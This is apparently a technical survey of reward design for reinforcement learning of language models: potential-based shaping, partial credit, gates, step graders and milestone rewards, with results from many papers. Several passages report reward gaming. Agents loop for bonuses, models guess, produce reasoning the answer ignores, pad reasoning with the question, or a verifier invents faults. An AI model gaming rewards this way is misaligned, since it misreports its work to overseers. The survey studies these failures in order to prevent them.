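Researchers met this problem long before they used reinforcement learning to train language models. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an account of a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The experimenters rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles, collecting the reward each time it turned towards the goal.

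Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state *s*. A move from state *s* to state *s′* then earns the extra reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is simply the change in potential.

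In a small example from Klassen's slides, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3 and steps away earn no bonus, one step forward and one step back give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back also loses 3. The same loop then gives 2 − 4 = −2, so the agent no longer gains reward by repeating it.

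The general result follows from adding up the extra rewards along a complete path. With γ = 1, they are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect which policy is best, but the final potential Φ(s_N) can because it depends on where the agent's actions lead.

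*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible end states. The first has a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the totals are 1,000 and 110, minus the same starting potential, so the agent prefers the first state. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends makes the agent prefer the second.

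For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the episode ends with the complete response. Suppose the reference answer is 100, the potential of the prompt is 0, and the potential of a complete response is max(0, 1 − error/100). The totals, including an exact-match reward, are:

| Final answer | Exact match alone | Plus shaping, final potential kept | Plus shaping, final potential set to 0 |
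|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping a nonzero final potential amounts to adding a distance bonus to the exact-match reward, and the guarantee does not cover such a bonus. Setting the final potential to zero restores the guarantee but removes all the partial credit. In standard GRPO and RLOO, every token in a rollout shares one advantage, which depends only on the total reward. Shaping with a final potential of zero adds the same constant to every total in the group, so subtracting the average cancels it. Such shaping can help only an algorithm that gives different credit to different steps.

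*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applies potential-based shaping to language models, using a learned score for the reasoning as the potential. It sets the prompt's score to zero, so the shaping rewards add up to the final response's score. The paper states a theorem that this shaping doesn't change the best policy. By Grześ's analysis, the telescoping sum alone can't establish this, because the final score remains in the total. The result therefore has to depend on how the paper combines that score with its correctness reward.

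Ng and colleagues proved that an extra reward outside this form may lead to a worse policy unless the designer can make further assumptions about the task. One such assumption is that the model can always reach the right answer and that nothing else earns as much. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a milestone bonus given only once can change which course of action earns the most.

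### Making near misses worth less

Designers can keep some partial credit but reduce it relative to the reward for full success, for example by squaring the graded score or averaging it with an exact-match reward. In both cases, a correct answer still receives a reward of 1.

| Reward | Near miss with a graded score of 0.5 | Near miss with a graded score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Graded score | 0.50 | 0.90 |
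| Squared score | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Average of graded score and exact match | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |

The policy that is right 40% of the time receives 0.4 under all four rewards, so squaring or averaging is enough to make it better than a policy that always gives a safe near miss with a graded score of 0.5. Neither is enough if the near miss scores 0.9.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, tested squaring on programming problems. Their reward is

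(k / n)²

where *n* is the number of tests and *k* is the number that the program passes before its first failure. A program that passes the first half of the tests and then fails earns 0.25. The order matters a great deal. If a program fails only one test out of 100, it earns 0.98 when that test comes last and 0 when it comes first. This makes sense if the later tests are harder, but with an arbitrary order it would add noise.

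The researchers trained a version of Qwen3-4B using GRPO. Some prompts contained a new problem, and others asked the model to improve or recheck one of its earlier solutions. The table shows the share of problems solved in one attempt.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| Pass or fail | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Linear | 68.2% | 59.9% |
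| Squared | 70.4% | 61.6% |

The squared reward also did best when the model could revise its solution up to 16 times, reaching 76.0% and 67.8%, compared with 70.6% and 61.4% for pass or fail. Its lead over the linear reward in single attempts is small, at three or four problems on each benchmark, while its lead over pass or fail is about ten or eleven.

These results conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who found that a plain pass rate did no better than a strict reward. One difference is that Fu and colleagues stop giving a program credit at its first failed test, so passing many easy tests later can't make up for an early mistake. The benefit may also look larger than it is because the strict-reward run barely improved on the starting model. The revision prompts don't seem to explain the gap, since a model trained with the squared reward on the original problems alone still reached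 67.0% and 58.0%, more than the strict reward achieved with the revision prompts.

Squaring also changes which failed programs GRPO reinforces. If four programs have linear scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Squaring the scores changes these to 1.68, −0.15, −0.76 and −0.76, so the second program becomes less likely instead of more likely. But if every program scores either 0.4 or 0, squaring has no effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the change in scale.

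Averaging a graded reward with exact match keeps near misses from outscoring correct answers in the same group, but it doesn't stop the model from learning a safe near miss on problems it never solves. When a group has no correct answers, the exact-match part is zero for every rollout, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation scales the graded part back up to full size. Removing that division would help, and so would reward tiers or discrete judge scores when they give the failed answers equal rewards.

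The VeRPO experiments and those of Xiao and colleagues provide some evidence that combining a graded reward with a strict one works better than using the graded reward alone.

### Paying extras only for correct answers

Some designers use a gate, which multiplies the less important parts of a reward by a measure of correctness. After the collapse, Verma changed the search agent's reward to

F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (grounding credit − penalties)

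where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The factor in front of the brackets is 0 for an answer with no correct words, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A completely wrong answer can no longer earn anything for being well grounded.

This gate does not reduce the credit for near misses in the answer itself, so an F1 of 0.5 still earns 0.5. It also weakens the penalties. A model that makes twenty pointless searches loses part of its reward if it then answers correctly, but is not penalized for them if its answer is completely wrong. In a later chapter on web tasks, Verma recommends leaving penalties for invalid and repeated actions outside the gate.

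Verma reports that the reward exploitation stopped after this change. When Verma removed the gate from the final set-up, training did not collapse, but the results were worse. A gate with fixed weights gave even worse results. The same small and inconsistent evaluations make it hard to say how large the benefit was.

A hard gate, which gives the extra rewards only for fully correct answers, blocks near misses more completely. But it gives no guidance when the model almost never succeeds, because nearly every attempt then earns zero for the gated terms. This is the problem that partial credit was meant to solve. Verma argues against a hard gate partly because a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable, but an ordinary policy gradient doesn't need this, as it uses only the reward's value.

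One way around this is to add a hard gate only after the model has learned to succeed. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a small open model that was first trained on programming problems with the pass rate as the reward. Once the model could solve problems reliably, a second stage added a bonus for efficient algorithms, which a program could earn only by passing every test. The bonus also lowers the relative value of a near miss. If it is worth 0.5, a program that passes 90% of the tests earns 0.9 out of a possible 1.5, ignoring the reward for format. Performance on LiveCodeBench rose across the two stages, but the improvement could have come from the gate, the additional training, or both.

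### Graded rewards first, exact match later

Another option is to use partial credit only until the model begins to succeed. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this on DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems. Their main experiment used puzzles based on a 2010 computer game. In a typical puzzle, the model must write a program that accepts a robot only if the tape it carries contains a certain sequence of colours. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions in its training data.

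The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, failed every puzzle in this family even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on 742 puzzles and tested it on 100 others:

| Reward during training | Result |
|---|---|
| All tests passed | No progress |
| Pass rate | Levelled off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| Pass rate for about 100 steps, then all tests passed | Under 1% of programs passed every test for about 450 more steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

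Training on the pass rate alone probably stalled because a program can pass many of the tests without solving the puzzle. For instance, a program that rejects every robot passes every test where the tape lacks the required sequence. After the switch, such a program gets no reward. Groups without a full solution then cause no update, so the model stays roughly where the first stage left it until it happens to write a program that works.

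With 48 puzzles per step and 16 programs per puzzle, even a success rate of 0.01% would produce a working program about once every 13 steps. A program that is the only success in its group gets an advantage of 3.9. The puzzles all belong to one family, so learning to solve one probably helps with the rest, which would explain the sudden rise.

Li and colleagues found no lasting gain from the same switch on ordinary programming problems, many of which their models could already solve. But Sun and colleagues report that a short first stage made training faster and smoother when the model started with a low but non-zero success rate, so the benefit isn't limited to problems the model never solves.

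Training on easier problems first can also lead to the first successes, without partial credit. The researchers also trained the model on simpler puzzles and then on an intermediate family before the target puzzles. This led to nearly complete success when the intermediate puzzles involved matching patterns, but not when they treated the colours as binary numbers, though the two families were similarly difficult. This approach requires a suitable family of easier problems, whereas using the pass rate as a reward requires only the tests.

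Rewarding the pass rate was not enough on a harder family of puzzles. The pass rate rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a program that passed every test. Switching to the strict reward at that point would have left no successful programs to reinforce.

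## What a reward on the final answer misses in the reasoning

A reward on the final answer changes the probability of the whole rollout, including reasoning that the grader never checked. Suppose a model answers a four-option question. In half of its rollouts it guesses and is right 25% of the time. In the other half it reasons soundly and is right 90% of the time. The average exact-match reward is 0.575.

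| Rollout | Share of all rollouts | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | 45% | 1 | +0.425 |
| Sound reasoning, wrong answer | 5% | 0 | −0.575 |
| Guess, right answer | 12.5% | 1 | +0.425 |
| Guess, wrong answer | 37.5% | 0 | −0.575 |

Guesses have an average advantage of −0.325 and sound reasoning has one of +0.325, so training discourages guessing overall. But it reinforces each correct guess as strongly as a sound solution, and about 22% of the rollouts it reinforces are guesses.

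Guessing can also earn more on average than careful work, for example when a question is so hard that a careful attempt succeeds only 20% of the time and a guess succeeds more often. A graded reward can favour guessing even when careful work is reliable. Suppose an estimate always earns 0.9, while a derivation is exact 85% of the time and otherwise earns 0. The estimate earns more on average (0.9 compared with 0.85), although exact match would give it nothing. Rewarding near misses often involves this trade-off, but here the model also stops writing a derivation that someone could check.

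### The case that outcome rewards favour correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that the average effect is strong enough to improve reasoning. Let α be the probability of a right answer after correct reasoning, β the probability after incorrect reasoning, and *p* the share of rollouts with correct reasoning. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. In a large group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average GRPO advantages are therefore

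correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

Correct reasoning has a positive average advantage whenever α is greater than β. In the four-choice example, α is 0.9, β is 0.25 and σ is 0.494, so the average advantage is +0.66 for correct reasoning and −0.66 for incorrect reasoning.

Wen and colleagues define correct reasoning as logically accurate and complete. This makes the assumption easy to satisfy, because a complete and valid derivation nearly always ends in the right answer. But "incorrect reasoning" then includes both guesses and careful attempts with a single mistake, and the theorem doesn't determine which of these training makes less common. If the model can't yet avoid mistakes on a hard question, it may get more reward by guessing, even though its few valid derivations have a positive advantage. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail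 when a model's biases happen to produce right answers, and that training could then reinforce bad reasoning.

Their experiments use a stricter version of pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. The ordinary version can overstate the ability of a model that guesses. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts.

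Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with an outcome reward. On ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up as *k* grew. On the stricter measure, which also requires correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems for every *k* up to 1,024. Its lead was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. A language model with 8 billion parameters checked the reasoning in each solution several times. The researchers confirmed its verdicts by hand only on some of the hardest problems.

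They also repeated the training themselves and found that the share of right answers with correct reasoning began to rise within the first few steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. An outcome reward can do little to correct these flaws, because a group in which every answer is right produces no update.

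### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

Outcome rewards can make the problem worse for models that reason about images. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the reasoning derives X = −11 but the final answer is 10. The rollout earns full reward because 10 matches the reference.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an exact-match reward and with three additions to it. The first came from a step grader, a model that judged each reasoning step right or wrong. The second came from a language-model judge that scored each rollout from 0 to 1. For the third, the judge ranked only the rollouts with right answers. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, first counting all right answers and then counting only those supported by their reasoning.

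| Training reward | Right answer | Right answer with consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Exact match | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Exact match and step grader | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Exact match and judge's score | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Exact match and ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

With an exact-match reward alone, accuracy rose by 4.6 points, but almost all of the gain came from answers that the reasoning didn't support. During training, the share of responses with a right answer and inconsistent reasoning rose from 2% to 6%. This share also rose in a smaller model, where it started higher.

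The ranking reward gives a rollout one point for each correct rollout it beats and half a point for each tie, divides by the number of comparisons, and subtracts the average. If the judge ranks A first, B and C equal second, and D last, their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while wrong answers earn 0. The judge can therefore change which correct solutions training favors, but it cannot give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one. Jia and colleagues also found that when they repeated the judging, rankings varied less than separate scores. Part of this stability is automatic, because wrong answers always have a ranking reward of 0.

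Reasoning can also be consistent with the answer without having contributed to it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures that contribution by cutting the reasoning short at each token and checking how likely the model already is to give its eventual answer. If the probability is the same at every point, the reasoning made no difference and the score is 0. If it is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 from then on, the score is 0.18 (using natural logarithms). The paper's other measure tests whether the reasoning is clear enough to stand alone. A second model reads the reasoning, with the answer removed, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passes if the second model gives the same answer both times.

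Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, including geometry, matrix operations and logic puzzles, with rewards from 0 to 1 for the final answer. During training, the answer came to depend less on the reasoning in 19 tasks, and the reasoning became less sufficient on its own in 17. They then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where the measures of both properties had ended below 0.15, this version was on average 5 points more accurate than the reasoning version, but it was 18 points less accurate on the other tasks.

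This helps explain why the findings differ. An outcome reward supports reasoning when the model needs to reason to reach the answer, as on the AIME problems. When the model can find the answer directly, the reward doesn't affect whether the text before the answer is useful, and that text can get worse. Both of Yu and colleagues' measures reliably rose only on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that, in arithmetic, training with verifiable rewards changes the distribution of final outputs rather than how the model internally represents reasoning errors.

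A small amount of supervised training can help. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues trained the model on a stronger model's reasoning, without the final answers, before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, the first measure was about 0.4 at the end of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.05 without them, and the share of reasoning that could stand alone rose from under 10% to about 65%. Accuracy also improved.

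Adding either measure to the reward also worked, without reducing accuracy. But a model could then exploit the reward by copying the question into its reasoning, which would pass the second test. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the test after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained.

### Grading the steps

A process reward addresses the problem more directly by scoring the reasoning. In an early comparison on grade-school maths, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022) found that feedback on final answers and human feedback on individual steps led to similar rates of wrong answers. But correct reasoning required feedback on steps or a learned grader that imitated it. Among right answers, their best system reduced the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%.

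In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition problems and trained a step grader on them. When this grader picked the best of many sampled solutions, the solution it picked had the right answer for 78.2% of test problems, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues used the graders only to choose between finished solutions, so their result doesn't show what happens when a model trains against a step grader.

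Later work has overtaken both results. In about a year, training on final answers alone took models from poor to near-perfect scores on competitions with numerical answers. Language-model judges and automatic estimates have replaced much of the human labelling. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, say that learned step graders see limited use in reinforcement learning because labels are expensive and models easily exploit the graders.

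A step grader can also lose accuracy as the policy changes. Jia and colleagues found that their grader helped early in training, but the benefit faded as the model's responses grew less like the text the grader had learned from. By the end, the grader had kept inconsistent reasoning from increasing, but it had also removed almost all of the model's gain in accuracy.

Even a grader that judges the correctness of each step perfectly can reward steps that don't help solve the problem. For example, a model can expand (x + 1)² into x² + 2x + 1 and then factor it back, which takes two correct steps and makes no progress. If each correct step earns 0.1 and a right answer earns 1, repeating this pair of steps ten times earns 2. Averaging the step rewards instead of adding them removes the incentive to write more steps, but a solution made of correct but useless steps still gets the highest possible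 average.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared step and outcome rewards on a model with half a billion parameters. Training on step rewards alone often produced reasoning that contradicted itself even though each line was plausible.

### Grading whole proofs

A proof problem already states the conclusion, so a reward for reaching it would be meaningless. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that models trained on numerical answers still frequently wrote invalid proofs and often judged flawed proofs to be valid.

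They therefore trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and give it a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs in the same way. The verifier's reward was

1 − |verifier's score − mathematician's score|

Like any outcome reward, this graded reward could be earned with faulty reasoning. If a proof deserved 0, the verifier could get the full reward by scoring it 0 and inventing a fault. The researchers trained another model to check whether the listed faults existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained just as accurate. The ratings came from the same checking model, so they are not an independent measure of the improvement.

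The verifier was then used to reward a model that wrote proofs and assessed its own work. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment for 24%. A worthless proof with an accurate self-assessment could earn 0.24, while the same proof presented as perfect earned 0. In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by the models entirely replaced human scoring of new proofs.

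Shao and colleagues report that the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked the proofs. For each problem, the model searched through many candidate proofs and revised them in up to 16 rounds. The results therefore show that a graded reward for proofs can be part of a very strong system, but not how much the reward contributed.

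### Estimating the chance of success

Another approach rewards a step for how much it raises the chance of a right answer. To estimate that chance, a program stops a rollout after a step, has the model finish it several times, and counts the right answers. If four of eight completions started before a step are right, and one of eight started after it is right, the step's reward is 1/8 − 4/8 = −0.375. This method needs no human labels and gives no credit to correct steps that don't make a right answer more likely.

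The method takes a lot of compute, since a rollout with ten steps and eight completions per step needs 80 partial rollouts. Its estimates are noisy when there are only a few completions per step, and they are all 0 on problems the model never solves.

It doesn't detect bad reasoning either, because the estimates depend only on final answers. Suppose that in the four-choice question the model writes "it's probably C" and C happens to be right. If the model nearly always keeps that answer, its chance of success rises from 25% to almost 100%, so the guess receives a credit of about 0.75.

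Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO with an outcome reward already includes an estimate of how well the model does after a given opening. When several rollouts in a group begin with the same tokens, the gradient for each shared token is the same in all of them, so their advantages add up. The update to the shared opening is therefore the same as if each of those rollouts had received their average reward, and this average is the estimate.

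In one example, a group has six rollouts. Three share an opening and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the other three earn 0.5 each. The rollouts with the shared opening average 0.33, below the group average of 0.42, so training makes that opening less likely even though it led to the best rollout.

The proof assumes that every token in the batch has equal weight in the loss, and that the algorithm makes only one update per batch, so that GRPO's limit on the size of an update has no effect. The implicit reward does nothing unless rollouts share an opening. Sullivan and Koller looked for shared openings while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, and found them in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six rollouts and in all 1,100 groups of 36.

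This is easy to satisfy, because two rollouts share an opening if they begin with the same word. Once they differ by a single token, they never share credit again, even if they later do the same algebra. The shared portion grew during training as the model's responses became more alike. But the theorem only restates the ordinary GRPO update and adds no information to it, so a lucky guess is still rewarded as much as a sound solution.

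The description did suggest a change to the algorithm. An opening that appears in three rollouts counts three times, which can make the model settle on common openings too quickly or abandon a promising one. Sullivan and Koller's version, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it. It raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks in three of four comparisons:

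| Model and penalty coefficient β | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, β = 0 | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, β = 0.04 | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, β = 0 | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, β = 0.04 | 10.0% | 9.7% |

Some of these benchmarks are small, and the largest gain is partly due to a poor baseline, since ordinary GRPO left that model below its starting accuracy of 51.8%. The change also has a theoretical drawback. Counting common openings more often makes the update follow the expected reward, so λ-GRPO follows it less closely in order to keep the model generating rarer openings.

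### Progressive point matching

A milestone is an intermediate result that later steps can use without repeating its derivation, such as a lemma in a proof. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, reward a model for reaching milestones taken from a single reference solution. If φ is the number of milestones reached so far, each segment of a rollout earns

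φ after the segment − φ before it

The sum over all segments is the number of milestones reached by the end. This is an ordinary outcome reward if the final answer is the only milestone, and close to imitation if every token of the reference solution is a milestone.

Counting milestones can penalize a good solution that differs from the reference. Suppose a problem has five milestones, the last of which is the answer:

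| Rollout | Milestones reached | Simple count | Credit with the shortcut rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference but never reaches the answer | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reaches the answer by another route | 1, 5 | 2 | 5 |

Under the shortcut rule, a milestone counts as reached once the model has reached every milestone that depends on it. For example, a lemma is no longer needed once the model has established everything that depends on it. Every milestone leads to the answer, so reaching the answer earns credit for all of them.

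Fu and colleagues prove that this reward and an outcome reward have the same best policies if some policy always reaches the answer. The total reward is at its maximum only when the rollout reaches the answer, so a policy must always reach it to earn the highest possible average.

The method still gives credit for unfinished work, whereas potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero would cancel that credit. The near-miss problem can therefore return when the model can't always succeed.

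The implementation also departs from the theory. A language model reads the reference solution and decides which milestones make others redundant, under instructions not to let the final answer replace specific derivations or case analyses. A correct solution by an unusual route may therefore miss some credit, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

Another language model judges which milestones appear in a rollout. It is instructed to check whether the stated result is correct, not whether sound reasoning led to it, so each milestone is a small outcome reward. To earn full credit step by step, the model being trained has to state more correct results, which makes a lucky guess less likely to succeed. However, a guess at the final answer can still earn credit for most or all of the milestones at once.

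### Signal strength on long tasks

The main advantage of milestones is a stronger training signal on long tasks. Fu and colleagues measure the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, the size of its average divided by its standard deviation. They assume that a task has *n* milestones and that the model reaches each one with probability *p* after reaching all the earlier ones. The table shows how the ratio changes with *n*, ignoring constant factors.

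| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio | Change from 10 to 40 milestones if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | p^(n/2) | 28 times weaker |
| Share of milestones, same credit for the whole rollout | 1/√n | Half as strong |
| Credit for each turn, independent milestones | √n | Twice as strong |
| Credit for each turn, milestones in a chain | Constant | About the same |

The noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of rollouts, so offsetting a signal 28 times weaker would take about 800 times as many rollouts. Giving each turn its own credit helps because luck in one part of a rollout no longer changes the update to the other parts. The result for whole-rollout credit requires further conditions on how the milestones depend on each other.

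Fu and colleagues tested the prediction on sets of independent arithmetic puzzles and on chains of matrix operations. The advantage over an outcome reward grew with task length in both, and more slowly for the chains, as the theory predicts. They then used GSM-Infinite, a source of synthetic maths problems of adjustable length, and split each rollout into four segments. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-1.7B after equal amounts of training.

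| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Probability of the reference solution (VeriFree variant) | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Milestones, whole rollout | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Milestones, each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

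Credit for each segment did slightly worse than an outcome reward on the shortest problems but clearly better on the longer ones. Rewarding the correctness of each segment did worse than the outcome reward at every length, which fits the concern that a step can be correct without helping to reach the answer.

The gain depended heavily on other changes to the training method. For problems with 24 operations, Fu and colleagues had added an outcome reward to the milestone reward and removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Success fell from 19.1% to 6.3% without the outcome reward and to 7.1% with the division restored, both below the 9.1% for an outcome reward alone. The milestone method also ignored rollouts that ran out of space. The researchers report the effect of these changes only for milestones, so some of them might have improved standard GRPO too.

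### Results on hard mathematics

Milestones helped only a little on real maths problems when the model could already solve many of them. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on problems from Polaris, a collection with numerical answers. After training with milestones, the model solved 45.9% of held-out problems in one attempt, compared with 44.1% after training with an outcome reward and 46.1% with the VeriFree variant. Milestones did better than the outcome reward on a 2025 Harvard–MIT competition (37.9% compared with 35.4%) but worse on the 2025 AIME (53.5% compared with 56.0%).

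The difference was clearer on problems that the model almost never solved. The researchers selected 382 problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all 16 attempts but had solved at least once after seeing the start of a solution. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on these with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per response. At the start of training, the model never reached a right answer within that limit. After training, they tested it with a limit of about 16,000 tokens.

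| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Correctness of each segment | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| POPE | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Milestones without the shortcut rule | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Milestones | 3.5% | 14.8% |

POPE shows the model the beginning of a reference solution for half of the training prompts. With an outcome reward, about 0.2% of rollouts were useful for training, compared with about 95% with milestones. When the model had to reach the milestones in the reference order, the success rate in eight attempts fell to 3.2%, so the freedom to take another route was important.

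A success rate of 3.5% is still low, and the test appears to use the training problems with a longer limit. If so, it measures learning more than generalization. The method also needs a reference solution for every problem. With four segments per rollout and 128 rollouts per step, the standard set-up needs 512 judgments for each update. The judge can be fairly small, and several language models gave similar scores.

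When the training limit was raised to about 8,000 tokens, the model solved slightly more problems in one attempt (3.9%) but fewer in eight (12.5%). The shortcut rule no longer helped in single attempts, where the version without it reached 4.1%. The model's responses had become much shorter because it tended to guess an answer and stop reasoning early. The researchers suspect that it was under pressure to finish within the limit. With the earlier, shorter limit, it could almost never finish, so it had to earn its reward from the intermediate results. The shortcut rule may add to this pressure, since a right guess earns credit for milestones that the model never worked through.
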